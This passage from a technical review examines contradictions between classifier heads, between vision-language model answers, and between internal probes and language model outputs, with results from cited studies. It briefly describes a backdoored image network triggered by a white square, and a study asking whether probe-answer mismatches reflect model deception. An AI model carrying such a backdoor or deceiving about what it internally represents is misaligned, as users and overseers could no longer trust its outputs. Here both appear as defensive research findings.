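With a threshold of 0.5, the network labels the photograph both "dog" and "not an animal". A toy-shop scene counts against both "dog" and "animal", but the animal head gives it more weight.

The standard loss for a yes/no label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct answer. Here that is 0.51 for the dog head and 0.92 for the animal head, or 1.43 in total. If the heads had given 0.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for "animal", which is a possible combination, the total would also have been 1.43. No term in the sum contains both probabilities, so the loss adds no penalty for the first combination being impossible.

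Separate losses do discourage contradictions indirectly. The correct labels never describe a dog that isn't an animal, so heads that always matched them would never conflict. Heads that only gave the true probabilities for photographs with these features wouldn't conflict either, because dogs can't outnumber animals in any set of photographs. A contradiction therefore shows that at least one head gives a wrong probability, perhaps because it had too few examples or because a weighted sum is too simple for the task.

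### Data, labels and thresholds

Heads that learned from different data can contradict each other even if neither is wrong by the standards of its own data. Suppose engineers train the dog head on pet photographs, half of dogs and half of cats, and the animal head on street photographs, a tenth of which show an animal. A new photograph shows something furry. Its features are 1.5 times as common in photographs of dogs as in photographs of cats, and 6 times as common in street photographs with an animal as in those without one. The odds of "dog" are 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6. The odds of "animal" are 1/9 × 6 = 2/3, which is a probability of 0.4. Each head is perfectly calibrated for the kind of photograph it learned from, but a photograph can't be more likely to show a dog than to show an animal.

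A network can learn impossible combinations directly from errors in its labels. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) considered a rule that nothing can move towards and away from the camera car at once, but dropped it because some labels in their driving videos broke it by mistake.

Different thresholds can cause contradictions here too, for example if the heads give 0.6 for "dog" and 0.7 for "animal" but engineers have set the animal threshold at 0.8 to avoid false alarms. A single low threshold can also cause a contradiction when two labels exclude each other. A traffic light with 0.6 for red and 0.3 for green gets both labels at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5 or higher, both labels can pass only if their probabilities add up to more than 1, so the fault is in the heads' outputs, not the threshold.

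Finally, heads can match the training labels by relying on different cues. If every animal in the training photographs stands on grass, one head may rely on the animal's shape and another on the grass. The two heads then agree on the training photographs but disagree on a photograph of a dog on a sofa, because it contains an animal's shape but no grass.

### Broken rules in driving networks

Giunchiglia and colleagues measured how often driving networks break logical rules. They used 22 videos of about eight minutes each, in which every box around a road user or traffic light has one or more labels. The 41 possible labels cover 10 kinds of agent (such as "cyclist"), 19 actions and 12 locations.

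The researchers wrote 243 rules for these labels, 214 of which forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green on the same traffic light. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists others, including "A traffic light cannot turn left". Most of the remaining rules link an action to the agents that can perform it. For example, anything labelled as crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together the rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

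The team then tested six networks that give every label its own score, so each label's output works like a small head. With a threshold of 0.1, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and with a threshold of 0.9 the share reached 99%. The networks can't have learned this from the labels, because the researchers kept only rules that every annotated box in the dataset satisfied. More accurate networks weren't reliably more consistent. For example, RCGRU detected road events better than C2D but broke the rules more often.

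These percentages overstate how often labels clash, because two of the rules require labels instead of forbidding them. Every box must have at least one agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have at least one location. A prediction with no labels breaks only these two rules, and most of the networks' predictions broke about two rules. Few labels pass a threshold of 0.9, so the 99% is probably mostly boxes with missing labels. But some labels did clash, as all six networks labelled at least one traffic light both red and green at a threshold of 0.5, which means its scores for the two colours added up to more than 1.

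### Broad and specific labels

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can classify several properties without a separate head for each. A user can ask one model for a plant's species and then for its family. Because the species determines the family, the two answers can contradict each other, as the outputs of separate heads can.

*The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) tests this with about a million four-choice questions. Each question asks for one level of a classification, such as the order or the genus, and the three wrong options are labels that another model rated as similar to the image. The table gives results for photographs of plants, classified at six levels. The last column is calculated from the other two.

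| Model | Species right (%) | All levels right (%) | Share of plants with the right species but a wrong broader group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6 | 17.7 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.0 | 32.8 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 63.0 | 35.5 | 44 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 95.3 | 37.9 | 60 |

The last column shows how often the model got at least one broader group wrong when it got the species right. Every such case involves a broken rule. GPT-4o, for example, identified the species of 63% of the plants, but got at least one broader group wrong for 44% of those.

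Lucky guesses explain some of these conflicts. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a lucky guess about the species doesn't help with the family. If GPT-4o could identify some species for certain and guessed at random on the rest, about 12 points of its 63% accuracy on species would be luck. Luck can't explain the result for BioCLIP 2, a specialist biology model that matches images to text labels, because it got 95% of the species right and still had a higher rate of conflict than GPT-4o.

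Tan and colleagues argue that the open models lack knowledge of the classifications. They trained simple classifiers on the image features inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that the information needed to recognise each level was still present in the last layer. But its language model scored only 52% on text-only questions about animal classification. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o, which scored 97% on the text-only questions but still gave inconsistent labels to photographs. It identified the species in 64% of the animal photographs but got all levels right in only 43%.

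Larger models of the same generation did better, but newer models didn't always. Qwen3-VL-32B got all levels right for 19% of the plants, compared with 25% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-32B. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) describes the same pattern and a training method that reduces it.

### Heads at different depths

Some networks have several heads that predict the same property from different layers, so that the network can save computation by stopping early on easy images. In *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018), Kaya, Hong and Dumitras attached six extra heads to each of four standard image classifiers, at points between 15% and 90% of the way through the computation. In one test, they froze the weights of a trained network called VGG-16, so that adding heads couldn't change its final answers, and ran it on small photographs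 from 200 classes.

The final head was right for 59% of the images. For another 16%, or about two fifths of its errors, at least one earlier head was right. In some other tests, this share of errors was as high as half. The dog and animal heads read the same features, but these heads read different ones, because each layer transforms the previous layer's output. The researchers suggest that the first head relies on prominent shapes, while later layers pick up details that can mislead. The first head labelled a photograph of a banana correctly, but the final head focused on the exposed top of the fruit and labelled it "ice cream".

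Picking the right head every time would raise the accuracy to 75%, but this requires already knowing the answers. Seven heads also have more chances than one to give the correct label, even if their labels just alternate between a few plausible classes. A practical rule that stops at the first confident head raised the accuracy from 58.6% to 60.4%. The correct labels that later layers overturned had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct labels, so they rarely triggered an early stop.

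Stopping early helped far more when an attacker had caused the late errors. Kaya and colleagues tested a network with a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes it label almost any image with a small white square in the corner "dog". On images with the square, the fourth head was right 87% of the time and the final head only 12%. Stopping at the first confident head raised accuracy to 84%.

In the VGG-16 test, disagreement between heads was also a better sign of error than low confidence. Compared with the average correctly classified image, 24% of the images that the final head got wrong had higher confidence, but only 5.5% had less disagreement between heads.

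### Heads on tasks they weren't trained for

Heads can differ without contradicting each other. *What's in your Head?* examined the normally ignored outputs of language models with several heads. One of these models uses two heads to answer questions about a passage. Its extraction head learned to copy answers from the text, and its generation head learned to calculate numbers that the text doesn't contain. For a question about the combined population of three towns, the extraction head can't output the right answer, 72,024, because the passage gives only the three separate populations.

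On 400 questions of this kind, the extraction head found 56% of the numbers needed for the calculation, although nobody had trained it to. A similar head trained only on extraction found 20%. If the extraction head's "28,763" were an answer to the question, it would contradict "72,024". It makes more sense to read it as one of the numbers to be added, which is a different property from the total and doesn't conflict with it.

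The researchers also showed that the two heads depend on the same features. They swapped the features of the digit that the extraction head selected most strongly with those of another digit chosen at random. This changed the generated number for 41% of the questions. Swapping the features of the two digits that the extraction head rejected most strongly changed it for only 0.03%. The link weakened when the heads shared less of the network. With one more layer in the extraction head, the share of questions for which it found every number fell from 41% to 26%.

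Heads can influence each other in this way even if they learn from different data. In another model, a head trained to summarise news articles shared a network with heads that answer questions. When the researchers gave the model a question and a passage, the three sentences the summary head selected covered 79% of those needed for the answer. A summary head trained alone covered 69%, and three random sentences covered 53%. The output of an unused head is therefore not random, but engineers must work out which property it describes before counting it as a verdict.

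### Models that read and generate images

Some recent models can both answer questions about images and generate them, so researchers have begun to test whether the two abilities agree. *Unison* (2026), a benchmark for these models, includes internal consistency as one of its four dimensions.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026) listed more than 31,000 facts about 2,000 photographs, such as the colour of a car or the position of a person relative to a bench. They asked each model questions about the photographs and had it generate images from descriptions of the same scenes. A judge model scored every fact from 0 to 1, once for the answer and once for the generated image. The agreement score for a fact is 1 minus the difference between the two scores.

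Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average agreement of the nine models, at 0.706. A high score doesn't mean that a model is right, because two wrong results also agree. MMaDA-8B ranked third with 0.630, although it scored only 0.380 for its answers and 0.265 for its images. Weighting agreement by accuracy lowered its score to 0.144.

The test doesn't measure contradictions in the strict sense, because the answers and the generated images concern different scenes. If a model correctly answers that a car in a photograph is red and then generates a blue car from a description of a red one, it has failed to follow the description, but it hasn't assigned two colours to the same car. Many of the low image scores came from missing objects.

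Low agreement may also reflect little more than low accuracy. If every fact were either right or wrong and the errors in answers and images were unrelated, Gemini's scores of 0.740 for answers and 0.795 for images would produce an agreement of 0.740 × 0.795 + 0.260 × 0.205 = 0.64. For all nine models, this calculation comes within 0.10 of the measured agreement. The comparison is rough because the judge gave partial credit, but it suggests that any deeper inconsistency accounts for little of the disagreement.

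Wang and colleagues conclude that consistency depends on how closely training links the two tasks. This would fit the explanation based on separate losses, but their evidence is weak. Some of the models learn both text and images by predicting the next piece, while others use a different method for images. Average agreement is 0.589 in both groups, and the first group does better only after the weighting by accuracy. The models also differ in many other ways.

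Other tests come closer to a true contradiction. *LatentUMM* (2026) reports that models that generate good images often fail to stay consistent when they process those same images, and that earlier researchers blamed how the models were trained. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models answer questions both in text and with an image. The gap between the two abilities grows with overall performance among weaker models and shrinks among the strongest. A gap in accuracy gives only a rough idea of how often the answers conflict. If a model is right 80% of the time in text and 70% in images, it could give one right and one wrong answer on anywhere from 10% to 50% of the questions.

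The form of the question can also matter. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) compares models' answers to the same question given as text and as an image of that text. Inconsistency scores ranged from 10% to 90% across models, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the most consistent. The test included only questions whose text the model had transcribed correctly, so misread words can't be the whole explanation. Higher image resolution made the answers more consistent, and text colour also affected consistency. These conflicts are between two inputs rather than two heads, but both inputs ask the same question, so two different answers can't both be right.

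### Heads made to differ on purpose

Some engineers want heads to differ, because averaging different predictions can correct overconfidence. If one head gives its label a probability of 0.95 and another gives the same label 0.55, the average is 0.75, a less confident prediction than the first head's. Training several complete networks and averaging their predictions works well but takes a lot of compute. Using several heads on one network takes much less, but the heads may end up nearly identical if they all minimise the same loss.

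Galdran, Verjans and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Head Multi-Loss Model Calibration*, kept the heads different by training each with a different loss. With four classes and two heads, for example, one head might count errors on the first and third classes four times as much as errors on the other two, while the other head did the reverse. The researchers tested the method on images of colon tissue and on endoscopy images, using three types of network for each. On the tissue images, a standard network with one head had a calibration error of 5.8%. Using four heads with different losses reduced this to 3.1% and raised accuracy slightly, from 80.7% to 81.1%. An average of separate networks had a lower calibration error, 2.4%. On the endoscopy images, the four-headed network had a lower calibration error than the separate networks for all three network types.

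Part of the gain comes from having more heads. In the same test on tissue images, two heads had an error of 4.4% with the same loss and 4.5% with different losses. Different losses did help in the other five such comparisons, so they seem useful, but not in every case.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* uses disagreement between heads to find what the training labels leave undetermined. The paper cites a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain treating it. A classifier can do well on these images by detecting the drain, but it will then miss untreated patients. The training labels can't show whether the classifier is detecting the drain or the collapsed lung, because both fit the labels.

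Training the heads to make independent predictions on unlabelled images can lead them to rely on different cues. Rewarding opposite predictions wouldn't work, because a head could reverse another head's output while relying on the same cue. After training, engineers label a few of the images on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that gets the most right.

The researchers tested this on photographs of birds. In the training set, every water bird appeared against water and every land bird against land, so a network could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. They measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Two heads trained to differ, with 16 labelled images used to choose between them, reached 82.4%. Two separately trained networks reached 34.8%, and using labelled images to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%.

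The method needs unlabelled images that break the pattern in the training set, such as water birds on land. It can also be less accurate than other methods. On a set of celebrity photographs, its accuracy for the hardest group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a competing method that had extra labels to identify the groups during tuning. When neither method had those labels, the competitor's accuracy fell to 40.6%.

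The failure of the two ordinary networks in the bird test also gives engineers a reason to put less trust in agreement between networks. Ordinary training tends to favour the simplest cue that fits the labels, so separately trained networks can learn the same shortcut. If both rely on the background, they will agree that a duck on a lawn is a land bird.

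## Can a language model's internal state contradict its answer?

Researchers can often train a probe whose output contradicts a language model's answer, and in several recent experiments the probe was right much more often than the answer. In small models, much of this gap arises when the model's scores are turned into an answer, because a strong bias towards one answer hides useful differences in the scores. The rest is a contradiction inside the model if the probe reads a judgment that the model makes and uses, but not if the probe makes the judgment itself.

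### How researchers compare a probe with an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, called activations. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the final token's list into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The model converts the logits into probabilities and outputs one of the more likely tokens.

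Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations show if a conclusion follows from some premises. They usually take four steps:

1. Collect conclusions that they know to be valid or invalid.
2. Put each conclusion into a prompt, run the model, and record the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt.
3. Use part of the data to train the probe, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, as the dog and animal heads did with their features. The model's own weights don't change.
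4. Use the rest of the data to compare the probe's label with the model's answer to the same prompt, and both with the correct label.

Nothing in the model reads the probe's output, and the researchers, not the model's training, determine what the probe classifies.

Many studies report a probe's AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC measures only how well the scores rank the conclusions and doesn't depend on a threshold, a model's scores can have a high AUC even if all its answers are the same.

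### Early evidence of hidden knowledge

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. They found them without labelled examples, by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite readings. Their work suggested that activations can contain the right answer when the output is wrong.

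*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) found that only a few mismatches between a model's answers and a probe of its internal state looked like deception. In others, the model answered confidently while the probe was uncertain (confabulation), or the probe and the model each did better on different inputs (heterogeneity). The paper attributes most of the disagreement to different prediction pathways inside the model, not to an intent to give wrong answers.

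*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) probed the tokens that contain the answer and found cases where the model encoded the right answer but generated a wrong one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) scored candidate answers to factual questions from both activations and output probabilities. The scores from activations were better at identifying correct answers, with a relative gap of 40%.

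A later study, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), used a stricter comparison. It trained probes to predict whether models' written conclusions to logic problems were correct, then compared the probes with ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and format. The text features predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the text features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so readers could see the errors without access to the activations. This doesn't refute the earlier findings, which came from other tasks, but it shows that a successful probe isn't enough to establish hidden knowledge.

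### Three explanations

Three explanations could account for a probe being right when the model's answer is wrong. Each predicts different test results, though more than one may apply to the same model.

| Explanation | Expected results |
|---|---|
| The threshold is wrong | The model's output scores rank the cases about as well as the probe does, and moving the threshold corrects most of the wrong answers |
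| The answer stage loses information | The probe ranks the cases well but the output scores don't, so no threshold helps much |
| The probe works out the property itself | A classifier does about as well with only the text, or with early activations that contain only the inputs |

### A misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues found a clear case that fits the first explanation. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 1,200 logic problems, each with a list of premises and a candidate conclusion. The model had to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each invalid one differed from a valid one by a single change, such as an added "not".

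The model answered YES to every problem, so it was right half the time. A probe had an AUC of 0.964 and was right 89.8% of the time, even though it was tested only on proof structures missing from its training data. If the probe's errors were split evenly between valid and invalid conclusions, it contradicted the model's answer on about 600 problems and was right on about 540 of them.

The researchers then looked at the margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones (AUC 0.887), but every margin was positive. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one has 2.4. With a threshold of zero, the model answers YES to both. With a threshold of 2.93, the average value the researchers fitted, it answers YES to the first and NO to the second. Moving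 the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. It raised accuracy to 81.4%, mostly by lowering the margins until about half were negative, while the ranking changed much less. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero. A prompt can therefore change many of a model's answers without greatly changing how it ranks the cases.

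The gap was much smaller in larger models of the same family:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Right after moving the threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model did worse than the middle one because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. Those responses gave no verdict, so they don't contradict the probe.

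When the middle model's answer and the probe contradicted each other, the answer was right more than a third of the time. The model answered 82 problems wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). Since the probe was right on 95.0% of all problems, it must have been wrong on about 30 that the model got right. Together, the 52 and the 30 make about 82 contradictions. In the smallest model, a contradiction almost always meant that the answer was wrong.

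The smallest model already had the bias towards YES before the later stage of training that rewards answers people like, so that stage did not introduce the bias in that model. The study covers only artificial problems in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it can't show whether far larger models have the same fault.

### Information lost before the answer

Moving a threshold doesn't always close most of the gap. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on logic problems with three possible labels: true, false and unknown. They scored each label by adding up the log probabilities the model gave the tokens in a fixed answer string. On problems with unfamiliar wording, the 9-billion-parameter model gave "unknown" the highest score 999 times out of 1,000. Each label was correct for a third of the problems, so the model's accuracy was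 33%.

The researchers corrected the bias by adding a separate constant to each of the scores for "true" and "false". In one example, the correct label was "true", but the raw scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 to the score for "true" and 1.55 to the score for "false" raised them to −2.64 and −4.63, which gave "true" the highest score. They chose the constants so that each label would score highest on about a third of a separate set of problems. 25 problems were enough, and the researchers didn't need to know the correct answers, but they had to assume that the labels were equally common.

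| Parameters | Raw accuracy (%) | After the correction (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 33.3 | 38.1 | 66.1 |
| 4 billion | 33.3 | 57.0 | 77.4 |
| 9 billion | 33.3 | 60.2 | 83.0 |

The correction closed just over half of the gap between the raw scores and the probe for the two larger models, and about 15% for the smallest. It applies the same two constants to every problem, so it can't correct distortions that vary between problems. On Pythia models, an older family, the correction made no reliable difference.

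Yan and colleagues looked at the logits for the three labels just before the answer to find where the rest of the information went. In the largest model, these picked the right label 57.4% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a probe at the same position and 33.3% for the full answer string. The researchers conclude that the model loses information at the final matrix and again when the probabilities are added up over the whole string. The second loss is clear, but the first may be smaller than it looks because the logits had no correction for bias, and a misplaced threshold could explain some of their shortfall. The researchers also chose the answer string, and the model might do better answering in its own words.

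In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a gap between probes of a model's internal state and methods that use only its output. No threshold can explain the gap, but it appeared on only one kind of question. They gave 11 models questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each paired with either a correct or an incorrect answer. They trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and compared it with the output-only methods. In one of these, P(True), researchers ask the model whether an answer is true and record the probability it gives to "true".

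For Qwen2-7B, the probe had an AUC of 0.94. The paper reports an AUC for P(True) of 0.64 in one comparison and 0.48 in another, so it did little or no better than chance. Cho and colleagues explain that models assert misconceptions confidently, so the output reflects the misconception instead of the truth. But on three standard question sets, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as a simple classifier that used the activations, which scored 0.91 to 0.97.

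### Could the probe be working out the answer itself?

A probe trained on correct labels can learn to work out answers itself as well as to read the model's judgment. If the activations contain the numbers 327 and 471, a powerful enough probe could learn to add them, and its output would then differ from the model's answer whenever the model added them wrongly.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave it 800 additions of three-digit numbers, chosen so that it got about half wrong, and recorded its activations at the equals sign. They trained one set of probes on these activations to predict the first digit of the model's answer, and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the late layers, both sets were more than 90% accurate. When their predictions differed, the model's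 answer was usually wrong.

The model must do at least part of the addition. Probes could read the individual digits with 88% to 100% accuracy by layer 5, but they could reliably predict the true sum only in much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have predicted the sum as soon as the two numbers became readable.

A probe could get the right answer from a model's internal state even if the model itself never reached that answer. In 368 + 257, the hundreds digits add up to 5, and the carry from the tens makes 6. If a late layer contains the 5 and, separately, a faint sign of a carry, a probe could learn to combine them and output 6 while the model outputs 5. Sun and colleagues similarly think that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the sum, and that the model may fail to decode it fully.

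John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more general check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Researchers give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. In that case, the probe's high accuracy on the real task is only weak evidence of what the model represents.

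Yan and colleagues report that probes trained on random labels stayed at chance, with 30% to 34% accuracy. If they assigned a new random label to every problem, no probe could do better than chance on unseen problems, however much it could compute. The result would then rule out some errors in the experiment, but not the possibility that a probe solves the problems itself.

Another check is to train the same kind of probe on the same text, but with a model that has learned nothing. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained probes to separate true from false statements about animals. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the words alone weren't enough for the probes to separate the statements reliably.

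Even if the model does the computation, the probe may be detecting something simpler than the property it is labeled with. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the conclusions, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises, so much of what it detected was how plausible each conclusion sounded. For invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones but swapped who did what, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so on those cases the probe did depend on whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

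### Probes that read a different property

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some problems, they replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number, and the model had to continue from there. Probes detected the altered problems with an AUC of at least 0.98. They also detected kinds of error missing from their training data, with an AUC above 0.91.

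The ordinary versions of the models never expressed doubt in their answers, which the researchers describe as knowing but not saying. These answers don't contradict the probe, because the probe classifies an earlier step as wrong, while the answer gives the result of the final step. Continuing without comment isn't a statement that the earlier step was right, just as the absence of a box in a lidar detector's output isn't a statement that no pedestrian is there.

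The two properties were almost unrelated. Among the altered problems, the same probes predicted whether the alteration would turn a right final answer into a wrong one with an AUC of 0.47 to 0.53, no better than guessing. That estimate is probably imprecise, because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems and the alterations lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points, which left few such cases to predict. Still, these results give no evidence for treating every alarm from this probe as a sign of a wrong final answer.

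### When does a reading count as the model's own verdict?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating an internal state as something like a belief. The state should track the truth (accuracy), its readings should fit together logically (coherence), it should work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should rely on it to produce its output (use). A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and high probe accuracy satisfies only the first.

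Bao and colleagues tested coherence by training probes on simple statements about six topics, then applying them to negated versions of the same statements. A probe that detects truth should reverse its output when a statement is negated, but one that detects how familiar the statement sounds may not. For Llama-2-7B, the probes did no better than chance on the negated statements for any topic. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger and newer model, they beat chance on all six. Herrmann and Levinstein had blamed earlier failures with negation on the probes. Bao and colleagues reply that simple probes succeed when the model represents truth consistently. However, they counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar.

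The probes that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA did badly on uniformity, with an average AUC of between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. Training on several question sets at once raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. The first probes may have transferred poorly because they had learned to recognise popular misconceptions. They still worked when the researchers reworded the answers, but the reworded answers contained the same misconceptions. Recognising misconceptions would also explain how a probe could classify these answers correctly when the model's output didn't, because the activations might encode that a claim is a well-known myth without the model treating it as false.

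To test whether a model uses information in its internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the output changes. Cho and colleagues added the direction found by their probe to the activations of Qwen2-7B while it answered questions. Its error rate fell from 56% to 52%, and subtracting the direction raised it to 61%. Random directions made almost no difference. The direction therefore affects the answers, but not by much, since more than half were still wrong after the researchers added it. The researchers also call the direction necessary, because classifiers could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones once it was removed. That test shows that the classifiers need the direction, but not that the model does.

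Goel and colleagues had the model redo the earlier step when their probe raised an alarm, then continue from the new result. This cut the share of problems that set off the alarm from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy didn't rise to match. The signal the probe read was therefore probably not the immediate cause of the wrong answers.

Under the use criterion, an internal state counts as a verdict only if it influences the model's output. If the model always acted on that verdict, its answer would never contradict it, so a contradiction requires a verdict that influences the output but is outweighed by something else. Qwen3-0.6B comes close to this. Its YES-NO margin is usually higher for valid conclusions, so information about validity does affect its scores, but its bias towards YES decides every answer.

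Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs in its behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to look inside the model because language models did little besides output text, and because the usual method of paying people to reveal their beliefs makes no sense for a model. Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) shows that behaviour can reveal more than these reasons suggest. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, a game with hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others, such as whether to test a patient or accept a bet.

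Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all 16 outputs. They inferred this number from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, it correctly ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of outputs, while less capable models were much less predictable. They conclude that "belief" is a useful description of the capable models' behavior, whatever their activations contain. If so, a probe that contradicts one answer but agrees with most of the model's other outputs is good evidence that the answer is a mistake. A probe that contradicts all of the outputs may be measuring something other than belief.

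The same study found that a model's inferred belief changes as it reasons. A difference between a probe reading taken before the reasoning and the answer given after it may therefore show only that the model's assessment changed, just as a car's label for an object can change over time.

### Disagreement between layers

Researchers can also read a label from an intermediate layer without training a probe. With a method called the logit lens, they apply the model's final matrix to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, used this on true-or-false questions to measure how often the layers agree:

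internal consistency = number of earlier layers whose label matches the final answer ÷ number of earlier layers

If 24 of the first 31 layers in a 32-layer model match the final answer, the internal consistency is 24 ÷ 31, or about 0.77.

Answers that followed faulty reasoning tended to have lower internal consistency. One common method has a model answer the same question many times and picks the most frequent answer. Giving more weight to answers with high internal consistency raised this method's accuracy by 1.8% to 4.9%, depending on the model. But having a model write out its reasoning improved its answers and lowered its consistency, so consistency isn't a simple measure of quality.

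Many disagreements between layers are not real contradictions. The final matrix was trained to decode the last layer, so it may decode earlier ones incorrectly. In the early-exit vision networks, by contrast, each head was trained to classify from its own layer. In Llama-2-7B, the second-to-last layer gave "True" a probability above 90% on every question in one logic test. Xie and colleagues had to correct each layer's bias before comparing labels. The same threshold problem occurred in Qwen3-0.6B.

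They also trained separate probes on each layer of Llama-2-7B, which avoids the mismatch with the final matrix. Near the end of the model's reasoning, probes on the middle layers were more accurate than probes on later ones. This is consistent with later layers losing information, but a probe's accuracy can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Answers that the model later rejects

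A model can also contradict itself in text by giving an answer and then judging it wrong in response to a second prompt. Researchers call this a generator-validator gap. The model has changed its label if it withdraws the first answer, but if an application shows the user that answer and only logs the later judgment, the system is left with two conflicting verdicts, one of which must be wrong.

A model's later judgment of its answer is more useful the more accurate it is. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and its later judgments are right 90% of the time for both correct and incorrect answers. It will contradict itself on 26% of questions, rejecting a correct answer on 8% and an incorrect answer on 18%. The later judgment is therefore right in about 69% of the cases where the two conflict.

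P(True) judgments separated correct from incorrect answers well on standard question sets, where they may help, but poorly on TruthfulQA. The answers came from the datasets, not the models, so the results don't measure how often models reject their own answers. But they suggest that a model that repeats a misconception will often approve it afterwards. Even perfect agreement between a model's answers and its later judgments can be uninformative, because a model that always answers YES would approve all its answers.

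Some of these gaps may be due to chance. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inconsistency in a model's activations, its choice of tokens and its finished responses. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Before treating a model's rejection of its own answer as a conflict between generating and judging, researchers should ask the original question several times to see how much the answers vary.

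### Image features and the answer

In vision-language models, a conflict could also arise between the image encoder and the language model. The encoder turns a photograph into features, which the language model uses to answer questions. If a probe on the encoder's features outputs "dog" and the language model answers "cat", the language model may have lost information or be biased towards one answer.

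Some evidence suggests that the information can survive well past the encoder, including Tan and colleagues' result for the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. According to Villuri and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zhao, Xu and others found that the scores for the first token of a model's response contain useful information that later tokens lose. That suggests comparing a probe with those scores as well as with the finished answer.

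The third explanation is especially plausible for image encoders. A probe trained on photographs with species names learns the names from its labels, so it can identify a plant whose name the language model never learned. The encoder then supplies only a description of the plant, so even if the model's answer is wrong, it doesn't contradict any classification the encoder made.

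## How are contradictions detected and measured?

Comparing two outputs doesn't require the correct label, so disagreement is an easy warning signal to use during driving, when nobody labels the objects. But a comparison misses errors that both components share, and when they differ, it doesn't show which one is wrong.

### The disagreement rate

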